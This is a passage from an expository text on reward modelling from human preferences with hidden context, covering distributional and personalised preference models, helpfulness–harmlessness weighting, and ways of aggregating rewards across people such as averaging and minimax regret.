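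The categorical form replaces the normal curve with ten evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1 and learns a probability for each. The predicted chance of choosing A over B is the chance that a score drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B, plus half the chance of a tie. This form can represent two opposing sets of ratings, whereas a normal distribution has only one peak. For example, it can give a harmful response a 60% chance of scoring 1 and a 40% chance of scoring 0.

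Both forms treat the two scores as independent, although one person judged both responses by the same objective. Suppose two responses are equally harmful, but one is better written and everyone prefers it under either objective. Both scores should have wide spreads, yet independent draws from wide spreads would often rank the worse-written response higher, which no one does. Training on such pairs pushes the model to understate the spreads or exaggerate the gap between the means.

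To measure hidden context in a whole dataset, the researchers calculated the share of variation that the model can explain from the text:

r² = (variance of μ across responses) / (variance of μ across responses + average σ²).

| Trained on | r², mean-and-variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, without the label | 0.53 | 0.41 |

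Pooling lowered r² in both forms, so the missing label did affect the models' results. But a developer with only the pooled data would have a single figure and nothing to compare it with. An r² of 0.53, for example, came from the pooled data in one form and from the harmlessness data alone in the other.

The models that Zhang and colleagues used to find divided pairs also learned a spread. Learning the spread added 0.16 to the chance that a model rates a random divided pair as more divided than a random agreed one. However, the models trained on several annotators' judgements of each pair, which show disagreement much more directly than the single choices in HH-RLHF.

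### Ranking by the low end

A developer can use the spread in scores to rank responses cautiously. Suppose a harmful response has a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, while a refusal has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The 0.01 quantile, the level that a score falls below only 1% of the time, is 1 − 2.326 × 2 = −3.65 for the harmful response and −0.66 for the refusal. Ranking by this quantile puts the refusal first, even though the harmful response has the higher mean.

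Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on their pooled data:

| Model | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, low quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, low quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Without the quantile, both new models preferred the harmful response more often than the ordinary model did. So the improvement comes from the cautious ranking, and learning a spread does not help by itself. One possible reason is that an ordinary model can reflect mixed verdicts on a harmful response only by lowering the response's score, while a distributional model can widen the spread and leave the mean high. With the quantile, the categorical model made 22 fewer mistakes than the ordinary model on the 187 pairs. The mean-and-variance model made only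 nine fewer, a difference that could be due to chance.

The quantile also can't distinguish harm from other reasons for disagreement. In the admissions example, including the information about the grant has the higher average reward, because a minority badly needs it. But most users lose a little from reading it, so the low quantile that protects users from harmful responses would also favour leaving this information out.

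### What the comparisons don't determine about the spread

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, object that comparisons can't identify both the means and the standard deviations. Adding a constant to every mean leaves the predicted choices unchanged, as with ordinary scores. So does multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number, because the multiplier cancels in the formula. In the example above, the harmful response would still beat the refusal 60% of the time if all four numbers were ten times as large.

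Adding the same constant to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, changes neither r² nor the order of the quantiles. But people usually compare responses to the same prompt, so the constant and the multiplier can differ from prompt to prompt. If we add 100 to both means for one prompt, the choices stay the same, but the means vary much more across the dataset and r² rises. In practice, using the same parameters to score many prompts limits such changes, so r² depends on how the model generalises as well as on what people chose.

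A single pair is more ambiguous still:

| | Harmful response | Refusal | Harmful response wins | Higher 0.01 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | Mean 1, standard deviation 2 | Mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.5 | 60% | Refusal |
| Second version | Mean 1, standard deviation 0.5 | Mean 0.5, standard deviation 2 | 60% | Harmful response |

The win rate depends only on the sum of the two variances, so it can't show which response is divisive. The model has to learn that from comparisons with other responses. HH-RLHF has only two responses to each prompt, so the cautious ranking must have succeeded because of patterns shared between prompts.

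Fang and colleagues propose also asking people whether each response clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one, two absolute judgements they call anchors. Suppose the bars are at scores of 0 and 2, and 69% of people say that the harmful response clears the low bar and 31% that it clears the high one. On a standard normal curve, those shares correspond to 0.5 and −0.5. The standard deviation is the distance between the bars divided by the distance between these two points, 2/(0.5 − (−0.5)) = 2. The mean is the low bar plus 0.5 standard deviations, or 1. In the second version of the example, the shares would be 98% and 2%, so the anchors distinguish the two versions.

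If scores are normally distributed, these two shares determine the mean and the spread, and the comparisons only add precision. The fix therefore amounts to collecting a three-level rating, with the usual doubts about how consistently people rate.

Existing datasets mostly lack such ratings, so Fang and colleagues scored each response with an existing preference model or an AI judge and set the two bars at fixed quantiles of the scores. This undermines the interpretation of the spread. In the theory, people disagree about whether a response clears a bar, and the spread is inferred from how much they disagree. A single AI score always puts a response on the same side of each bar, so the anchors contain no information about how people differ. The learned spread may partly reflect how hard it is to predict the judge's score from the text.

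The anchors improved accuracy in most tests. Models trained on MultiPref scored between 78 and 82% on RewardBench with anchors, compared with 72 to 76% without them. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, two of the three anchored versions scored 56% and 58%, slightly below the ordinary model's 59%. With the newer HelpSteer3 data, the anchored models did better on both benchmarks. But they had also learned from a strong AI judge, which the other models had not, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from identifying the spread. When the researchers used an anchored model to pick the best of several responses, lower quantiles led to picks that a separate preference model scored higher.

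*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) similarly develops the categorical form, with a model that learns a probability for each level of a rating scale. Labels of good, normal or bad tie these levels to absolute quality. Adding the labels changed average accuracy over four benchmarks by at most 0.7 percentage points in either direction. They are mainly useful because they give a score meaning beyond the pair being compared, so a developer can set a minimum standard.

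### Keeping the label and choosing the weights

A developer who has recorded the objective doesn't need to infer it from the spread of scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that one could train separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness and combine their scores. Some newer datasets make this easy. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) reports that annotators for PKU-SafeRLHF judged responses on both objectives.

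Separate scores are now common. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a helpfulness model on 66,000 comparisons and a safety model on responses to 106,000 prompts, each labelled safe or unsafe. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) reports that using separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts balanced safety and avoiding unnecessary refusals better than using one preference model for all of them. Pooled ratings are still used, though. Tanwar and Atanasova counted over 28,000 monthly downloads of HH-RLHF in October 2026 and more than 500 public preference models trained on it. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), the widely used model InternLM2-7B-Reward learned a single score from over 2.4 million comparisons chosen to balance helpfulness and harmlessness.

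A developer who fits separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness must still decide how much weight to give each. Suppose a response that complies with a risky request scores 2 points higher than a refusal on helpfulness and 3 points lower on harmlessness. The refusal wins by 1 point if the scores are weighted equally, but the compliant response wins by 1 point if helpfulness counts double. The comparisons can't determine the weights because, as in the medical example, the size of a fitted gap doesn't show how much the difference matters.

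In a pooled dataset, this decision depends on how many comparisons each objective supplies. With the gaps above, people choose the complying response 88% of the time when they judge helpfulness and 5% of the time when they judge harmlessness. If each objective supplies half of the comparisons, the complying response wins 46% of them and the refusal gets the higher score. If helpfulness supplies 60%, the complying response wins 55%. Bai and colleagues collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. At that helpfulness share of 73%, the complying response would win 65%. The prompt reduces this effect in the original data by revealing the objective. Where it doesn't, the developer may be setting a safety policy by hiring more people for one task than for the other.

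Published weights are often rules of thumb. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, suggests starting with 2 for safety, 1 for helpfulness and 0.5 for format, on the grounds that harmful content is much worse than a mediocre answer. *ORPG* (2026) puts helpfulness and safety on a common scale and weights them equally. The choice of weights affects the responses users see. In an example from *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026), a model trained with a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness flatly refused a request for explicit content, while one trained with a weight of 0.5 declined but offered a milder alternative.

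A weighted sum can't express every goal, and it always lets enough helpfulness make up for harm. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which concerns recommender systems, instead combines the scores in a weighted geometric mean, so a low score on any objective lowers the result more. For example, suppose a harmful response has 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, and a refusal has 0.4 and 0.5. The harmful response scores higher if we add the scores, 1.0 to 0.9, but the refusal scores higher if we take their geometric means, 0.45 to 0.30. This method still needs weights, which the researchers tune by trial.

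Another option is to maximise helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) does this with separate models for helpfulness and harm, and releases the trained chatbot only if it passes a safety test on data held back from training. The developer has to choose the limit, and the harm scores need an absolute level. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt never determine that level, so safety labels for single responses are more useful here.

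Developers can also postpone the decision about how to weight helpfulness against harmlessness. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a preference model that takes a few example comparisons along with the responses it has to score. As the share of examples that favour answering rises, the model gets better at recognising when a chatbot should respond and worse at recognising when it should refuse, so whoever picks the examples is choosing the weights.

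A separate score also depends on the quality of its data. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) measures harmlessness with a classifier that detects toxic language. The model scored 0.999 out of 1 before any training, because a polite answer to a dangerous request isn't toxic. Human labels have a similar but subtler problem. Even when the comparisons covered only one objective, the mean-and-variance model left 11% of the variation unexplained for helpfulness and 23% for harmlessness. The crowdworkers had applied their own ideas of helpfulness and harmlessness, and we can't tell whose idea a choice reflects from a label that records only the objective.

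## Several choices by the same person

A dataset that doesn't record which reward function was behind each choice may still include an anonymous ID number for each annotator. Researchers can't read anyone's reward function directly from this number, but they can tell which choices came from the same person.

Knowing which choices came from the same person can help a great deal. Suppose half of a chatbot's users like long responses, half like short ones, and everyone picks their preferred length 90% of the time. Without that information, every choice between a long and a short response looks like a coin flip. If we know that someone has just picked a long response, the chance that they will do so again is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. After three long picks in a row, it is almost 90%, the highest accuracy possible for these users.

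### Inferring a hidden variable from a few choices

EM-DPO uses such groupings to sort people into a fixed number of types, and trains a copy of the language model for each. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, proposed a method that needs only one preference model and no fixed list of types. It represents whatever is distinctive about a person's preferences by a short list of numbers, z, and works as follows:

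1. A language model turns each response in a few of the person's comparisons, together with its prompt, into a list of numbers.
2. A small network, the encoder, combines these lists with the person's choices. It outputs a mean and a spread for z, since a few choices rarely settle what someone wants.
3. The program draws a value of z from this distribution.
4. The preference model takes z along with a response y and outputs a score, r(y, z). The same response can therefore get different scores for different people.
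5. The predicted chance that this person chooses A over B is σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z)).

Training adjusts the encoder and the preference model together to reduce

−log σ(r(chosen, z) − r(rejected, z)) + KL(distribution of z given the choices, starting distribution of z).

The first term is the usual loss, applied to another choice by the same person. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a fixed starting distribution. It penalizes information about the person, so the encoder keeps that information only if it improves the predictions enough. No one specifies what z should mean. For a new user, the encoder infers z from answers to a few questions, and the preference model needs no further training.

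Poddar and colleagues tested this on simulated users. In one dataset, two users both liked birds best and rabbits least, but one preferred dogs to cats and the other cats to dogs. In two others, each user judged responses by a single quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. The models had to predict each user's choices:

| | Single score | Spread of scores | Variational preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|
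| Pets, all pairs | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Pets, dogs against cats only | 63% | 71% | 100% |
| Two users with different criteria | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| The same, with a larger language model | 47% | 50% | 76% |
| Four users with different criteria | 53% | 53% | 61% |

The middle column shows results for distributional preference learning, which can represent disagreement about a response but not which side a particular person takes. The comparison overstates the new method's advantage, though, because the researchers removed the pairs on which all users agreed, and a single score can't do much better than chance on the rest. When they trained on only one user's choices, the two approaches did equally well (77%).

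They also trained simulated robots. In a maze where users wanted the robot to go to different places, the single-score model averaged their goals and sent the robot to the wrong place. With the new method, the robot usually reached the right one. The new method also did better than the single score in a test where 100 users ranked five places in a house for putting down a bowl.

In the pets example, a choice between a dog and a cat identifies the user, while one between a bird and a rabbit doesn't help. Poddar and colleagues therefore pick the questions whose answers should give the most information about z, and in simulated control tasks this halved the number of questions needed. In the language tests, the encoder used two to eight answers per user. The method still beat a single score when a quarter of those answers were wrong. When half were wrong, the answers held no information and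 the advantage disappeared.

### Shared prototypes

The method introduced in *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) allows less variety between people so that it can learn about each one from fewer choices. It learns a small number of prototypes from everyone's data and describes each person as a weighted average of them. Suppose the ideal response length is 100 words for one prototype and 400 for the other. Someone with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would have an ideal length of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 400 = 190 words, and would give higher scores to responses closer to that length. A second version averages the prototypes' scoring rules instead of their ideal points.

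For a new user, only the weights remain to be learned. Chen and colleagues prove that the number of choices needed per person then grows roughly with the number of prototypes, not with the length of the list of numbers that describes each response. But the theorem requires a number of known users that grows with the square of that length. For lists of 1,000 numbers, learning the shared part would take about a million people, though the experiments used far fewer.

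One experiment used summaries of Reddit posts, with simulated preferences based only on length. Most users preferred longer summaries and a minority preferred shorter ones. With ten choices from each new user, PAL predicted 92% of their other choices, compared with 55% for an earlier personalised method. On real people's choices between images, PAL predicted 70% correctly and the previous best model 68%. That gain may have nothing to do with personal taste, because PAL could beat the earlier model with just one prototype. Chen and colleagues suspect that strict instructions led the annotators to apply the instructions' criteria instead of their own.

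A user whose ideal is 600 words falls outside the range of the two prototypes, so no choice of weights will reach that ideal. Chen and colleagues suggest adding prototypes as new users arrive, but leave this to later work.

### A set of candidate rewards

In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) learn a set of reward functions from anonymous comparisons. They then use a few of one person's choices to pick the function that suits that person.

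Their algorithm starts with a pool of random candidates. It shuffles the comparisons, discards the candidates that get the first one wrong, then those that get the second wrong, and so on until one candidate or no comparison is left. If every remaining candidate gets a comparison wrong, the algorithm skips it. A survivor goes into the next pool, and the algorithm reshuffles the comparisons to choose another. It then makes small random changes to the new pool to create new candidates. Because each shuffle puts different comparisons first, the pool can keep candidates that fit a minority's choices.

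The target is a set of Pareto-optimal functions. A function is Pareto-optimal if no alternative fits all the choices it fits and at least one more. If every group has judged every pair without error, each group's own reward function qualifies, because fitting another group's opposing choice on a pair would mean getting its own group's choice wrong. That argument weakens when most pairs have only one judgement, as in most real datasets.

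The set can also contain reward functions that match nobody's preferences. Suppose half of the people like long, formal answers and half like short, casual ones, and each comparison varies only length or only tone. A function that favours long, casual answers fits half of the choices and is just as Pareto-optimal as the two real ones. Picking the right function then requires a few choices by the same person.

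Keeping complete reward functions has an advantage over learning a spread for each outcome, as this example, similar to one in the paper, shows:

| | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the first group | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for the second group | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each of the three places is worth 1 to half of the people and 0 to the rest, so all three have the same spread. But the same half values the first two places, so a robot that visits both gives a total of 2 to that half and 0 to the other. A robot that visits the last two gives 1 to each half.

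In the simulation from the admissions discussion, where outcomes above 0.8 were worth either 2a or nothing, the method recovered both reward functions, selecting them with 2% as many comparisons as it had trained on. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues also applied it to the pooled helpfulness and harmlessness data. The average of the candidates' scores favoured the harmful response in 17.6% of the test pairs, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary preference model, but its accuracy on helpfulness was lower, at 66.1% compared with 68.2%. Ranking by a low quantile of the candidates' scores reduced preferences for the harmful response to 15.0%, slightly worse than the 13.4% for distributional preference learning, which also used a low quantile.

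### Tests on real users

Simulated users differ in exactly the ways the researchers choose, so they can't show how much there is to gain with real people. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, compared several methods on real choices between Reddit summaries and between chatbot responses in Chatbot Arena. Training used the choices of "known" users, and each method then had a smaller number of choices from which to adapt to each new user:

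| | Summaries, known users | Summaries, new users | Chatbots, known users | Chatbots, new users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices per person | 100 | 50 | 25 | 12 |
| Single score | 63.2% | 64.3% | 80.3% | 78.1% |
| Variational preference learning | 57.0% | 56.9% | 64.9% | 61.9% |
| PAL | 56.9% | 56.4% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| LoRe | 65.3% | 68.4% | 81.3% | 78.4% |
| MRM | 70.0% | 69.8% | 80.7% | 77.2% |
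| PerSPL | 70.7% | 70.1% | 83.0% | 81.0% |

The second and third methods did worse than a single score, but they ran on much older and smaller language models than the other methods, so this isn't a fair test. The remaining rows all use the same description of each response. LoRe, like PAL, gives each person a weighted mix of shared scoring rules. MRM, from *One Adapts to Any* (2026), learns a starting model that adapts quickly to a new person.

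Knowing who made each choice improved the best methods' results on the summaries by six or seven percentage points. On the chatbot responses the gain was at most three points, about the size of the variation between training runs, and for new users MRM did slightly worse than a single score. The first test included only 40 people and the second only 38. Xu and colleagues calculated their margins of error by comparing training runs, so the margins don't cover how much the results might differ with other people.

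More choices per person barely improved accuracy. For known users in the summaries data, going from 100 to 150 choices raised PerSPL's accuracy from 70.7% to 70.9% and left MRM's at 70.0%. In a test with simulated users, going from 10 to 50 choices for each new user raised PerSPL's accuracy from 65.5% to 66.0%. Perhaps ten choices are enough to learn most of what these models can represent about a person.

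Real users rarely supply more than a few choices. *One Adapts to Any* found only 40 people with at least 50 annotations in the Reddit data, though those 40 averaged about 3,750 comparisons each. In PRISM, 1,287 people averaged six conversations each.

PerSPL tries to make up for this with responses that nobody has judged. It predicts whether a given person would like each one, keeps the confident predictions and trains on them as if they were labels. This requires comparing scores from different prompts, which is unreliable because the constant c(x) is undetermined. PerSPL therefore adds a penalty that pulls the average score of each pair towards zero. Training on unjudged responses lowered accuracy for known users by 2.9 to 6.5 points without the penalty and raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points with it.

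Labelled choices may not be the best source of information about a person. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) tested methods on people who had written several reviews. Each method picked one of 64 candidate texts for a person, and the researchers measured how closely its wording matched a reference text. A ranker that used no labelled pairs from the person did as well as variational preference learning, the best of the methods that fit a personal reward to labelled pairs.

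### Two people on one scale

A personal reward function is enough to choose responses for one person. Combining several people's rewards requires a common scale, which their choices don't provide. Take two people, Ana and Ben, and three lengths of answer:

| | Detailed | Medium | Short | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's reward | 3 | 2 | 0 | Detailed |
| Ben's reward | 0 | 2 | 3 | Short |
| Average | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | Medium |
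| Average if Ben's rewards are four times as large | 1.5 | 5 | 6 | Short |
| Average if Ben's rewards are a quarter as large | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.38 | Detailed |

Any of the three answers can be the best compromise, depending on how we scale Ben's rewards. Rescaling them doesn't change his choices if he chooses without error. If he makes errors, his choice rates also stay the same as long as his noise scales with his rewards, just as when the noise varied between prompts. The Bradley-Terry fit assumes the same standard noise for everyone, so someone who chooses carelessly gets small fitted rewards, however much the answers matter to them. For someone who always chooses consistently, the size of the gaps between fitted rewards may depend on little more than when training stopped.

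When Poddar and colleagues trained robots on personalized rewards, different values of z gave rewards of very different sizes, which made it hard to train one policy to serve all users. They tried dividing by the average reward, which failed badly, and by the largest reward, which worked fairly well. They preferred to replace each score with the probability, always between 0 and 1, that the user would choose that outcome over others drawn from the data.

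If we count a comparison of an answer with itself as a tie, Ana's repaired rewards in the example are 0.73 for the detailed answer, 0.55 for the medium one and 0.22 for the short one, and Ben's are the reverse. The medium answer has the highest average, 0.55, and rescaling Ben's rewards and noise together no longer changes this. But averaging each person's chances of choosing an outcome over its rivals, and then averaging over people, gives the Borda count again. If Ben cares four times as much as Ana, the short answer is best, but the repaired rewards can't show this. This limitation does little harm for a robot that serves one user at a time, because nobody has to weigh Ana's reward against Ben's.

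*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) defines rewards as comparable between people only when they are in a common unit. It quotes Luce and Raiffa, who wrote in 1957 that there seems to be no "outside thing" that two people can both measure. Money is the usual candidate, as in the payments for better responses, but other units are possible. Suppose further choices show that waiting a minute for an answer lowers Ana's reward by 1 on her fitted scale and Ben's by 0.25 on his. In minutes, Ben's rewards are then 0, 8 and 12, and the short answer ranks first. That ranking is justified only if a minute is worth the same to both of them, which is a judgement that none of their choices can confirm.

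### When one policy must serve everyone

A developer can't always personalise. A new user may have no earlier choices, and giving everyone the same answer may be better on questions of fact or safety. For such cases, Shirali and colleagues recommend the average reward, which counts everyone equally, because choices don't determine the constant added to each type's rewards.

Their proof concerns rules that combine all the types' rewards for a response into one number. Such a rule must rank responses in the same order whatever constant we add to each type's rewards, and many familiar rules don't. If we judge each answer by the lower of its two rewards, the medium answer is best for Ana and Ben, since it gives both of them 2. If we add 5 to all of Ben's rewards, the lower reward is now 3 for the detailed answer and 2 for the medium one, so the detailed answer wins. Multiplying the two rewards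 also changes the winner, because the detailed answer's product goes from 0 to 15 and the medium answer's from 4 to 14, while the third answer's stays at 0. Averaging keeps the order the same, because adding 5 to Ben's rewards raises every answer's average by 2.5.

In general, the rule's ranking of two responses may depend only on how much each type gains or loses by moving from one to the other. If Ana loses 1 and Ben gains 2, the ranking must be the same whatever their starting rewards. Among continuous rules, only those that rank responses by a weighted sum meet this condition. (As stated, the theorem requires the rule itself to be a weighted sum plus a constant, which is slightly too strong, since the cube of the average ranks responses in the same order as the average.) *The Sign Estimator* (2025) also aims for the average reward and describes it as justified under widely accepted axioms.

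The argument's weak point is its treatment of the scale of rewards. Shirali and colleagues assume that every type chooses with the same noise, so their proof changes the constant added to each type's rewards but never the size of the gaps between them. Without that assumption, the average fails their own test, as it did when we multiplied Ben's rewards by four. The argument shows that the average is better defined than its rivals if noise is equal across people, but gives little reason to prefer it otherwise.

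### Two labels per person

Anonymous choices don't determine the average reward, even with equal noise. Shirali and colleagues show that two choices from each person are enough for an approximate correction.

Suppose half of the people prefer A to B by a gap of 2 and the other half are indifferent. The average gap is 1. People choose A 88% of the time in the first group and 50% in the second, which gives 69% overall, and an ordinary fit turns this into a gap of 0.80. A better approximation to the choice rate is

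P(A chosen over B) ≈ σ(m) + ½σ″(m)V,

where m is the average gap, V is the variance of the gap between people, and σ″ measures how the curve bends. When m is positive, σ″ is negative, so disagreement pulls the choice rate down.

No standard estimator can find V from anonymous choices, but pairs of choices by the same person make it possible to estimate. If everyone shared one reward function, the chance that a person picks A on two occasions would be 0.69², or 47.7%. Here it is 51.3%, because people who picked A once are more likely to belong to the first group. Dividing the difference between the two probabilities by the square of the curve's slope at m gives V ≈ 0.94, close to the true value of 1. The corrected fit then puts the average gap at about 1.01. Nobody has to answer the same question twice, because a model trained on any two comparisons by the same person can learn to predict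 how such answers are correlated.

In the simulation with 40 responses in a circle, ordinary DPO favoured the middle response. The correction moved the policy towards the two outer favourites, as maximising the average reward requires. In theory the correction should have a strength of 1, but larger values worked better, so the approximation probably leaves out a good deal.

The correction can fail when a few people care much more than everyone else. In the admissions example with noisy choices, including the grant information has an average reward of +1.2, but the ordinary fit gives −0.34. The corrected equation has several solutions, and the one nearest the ordinary fit is −0.55, which is further from the true average. The variance shows that people differ, but not that the difference comes from a small group with a large gain.

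### Using only unanimous choices

With more information, a developer can find the average exactly. Suppose one person of each type judges every pair, and the types are equally common. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each type's odds of choosing A over B are the exponential of its reward gap. The chance that everyone chooses A, divided by the chance that everyone chooses B, is the product of these odds:

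P(all choose A) / P(all choose B) = exp(sum of the gaps).

Taking the logarithm and dividing by the number of types gives the average gap. In the admissions example, we could ask four high-income users and one low-income user about each pair. The gap is −1 for each high-income user and +10 for the low-income user, so the gaps sum to 6 and average 1.2, as expected.

All five choose the grant response only 0.5% of the time, and they almost never all choose the other response, so the developer discards more than 99% of the judgements. If people chose without error, these two groups would never agree about the grant, and the developer would have no judgements left to learn from.

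Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable for methods like DPO, which train the policy directly on choices. With more than three types and Bradley-Terry noise, any loss that yields the right policy given unlimited data must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. The theorem covers losses that depend on the responses only through the probabilities that the policy and the starting model assign to them. A developer who uses the disagreements must therefore accept an approximate answer or give up direct training.

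In the language-model test with simulated length preferences, the unanimous method raised the preference model's agreement with the average reward from 89.6% to 93.9%, and the policy's from 67.4% to 71.7%. But the simulated users judged each pair repeatedly until all three judgments agreed, so every pair ended up in the training data. The experiment therefore avoided the loss of data that makes the method impractical.

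Shirali and colleagues suggest a more practical method. The developer learns a separate reward function for each type, averages them, relabels the comparisons by the average, and trains the policy on the new labels. This uses all the data and leads to the right policy if the separate rewards are right, but it requires training and storing more models. It also depends directly on those rewards being on the same scale.

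### Limiting the largest regret

Maximising the average can leave a small group much worse off. Suppose the admissions assistant could drop its explanation of financial-aid forms. The shorter answer would gain 1 point for 95% of users and lose 15 points for the other 5%. The average change is 0.95 − 0.75 = +0.2, so maximising the average means dropping the explanation.

Chidambaram and colleagues propose that the developer choose the policy whose largest regret over all types is as small as possible. A type's regret is the reward it would get from its own best policy minus the reward it gets from the policy being evaluated. Regret here is measured over a whole population of prompts, whereas earlier it referred to a single clip of behaviour. This rule keeps the explanation, because dropping it gives the minority a regret of 15, while keeping it gives the majority a regret of 1.

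This rule also has an advantage when annotators aren't representative of users, because the largest regret doesn't depend on how common each type is. By contrast, if the minority makes up 7% of users instead of 5%, the average change falls to −0.12 and the average-reward policy reverses.

A better-known way to protect the worst-off group is to maximise the lowest reward, but Shirali and colleagues rule this out because it depends on the constants. Regret doesn't depend on them. Adding 5 to all of Ben's rewards raises his best possible reward and his actual one equally, so the difference stays the same. Their theorem doesn't cover regret, because regret depends on the type's best alternative as well as the rewards for the response being judged. Regret also works better when some people are hard to please. If no response is worth more than 1 to some type, maximising the lowest reward may sacrifice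 everyone else for tiny gains to that type, whereas the type's regret can't exceed 1 if its rewards are never below zero.

The scale still matters:

| | Detailed | Medium | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's regret | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Ben's regret | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben's regret if his rewards are four times as large | 12 | 4 | 0 |

With the original rewards, the medium answer has the smallest maximum regret, 1. If Ben's rewards are four times as large, the short answer has the smallest maximum regret of any single answer, 3, but a policy that alternates between short and medium answers reduces it to 2 for each person.

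To train such a policy, Chidambaram and colleagues first use EM-DPO to find the types and a policy for each. They then train a single policy on everyone's choices, starting with equal weight for each type. After each round they calculate every type's regret and give exponentially more weight to types with larger regrets. The calculation uses the probabilities that the separate policies assign to responses, so it needs no explicit reward function. But it depends on having the right types, which anonymous pairwise choices can't always identify.

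Ignoring how common a type is can also be a serious fault. In the earlier example, 1% of users would gain 200 from hearing the chatbot insult other applicants, while everyone else would lose 1. Leaving the insults out gives the small group a regret of 200, and adding them gives the others a regret of 1, so the rule adds them. It would add them even if only one user in a million enjoyed them, whereas maximizing the average reward would then mean leaving them out. The developer also decides how many types to look for. A larger number may separate out smaller groups with more extreme rewards, and any one of these groups can determine what everybody gets.
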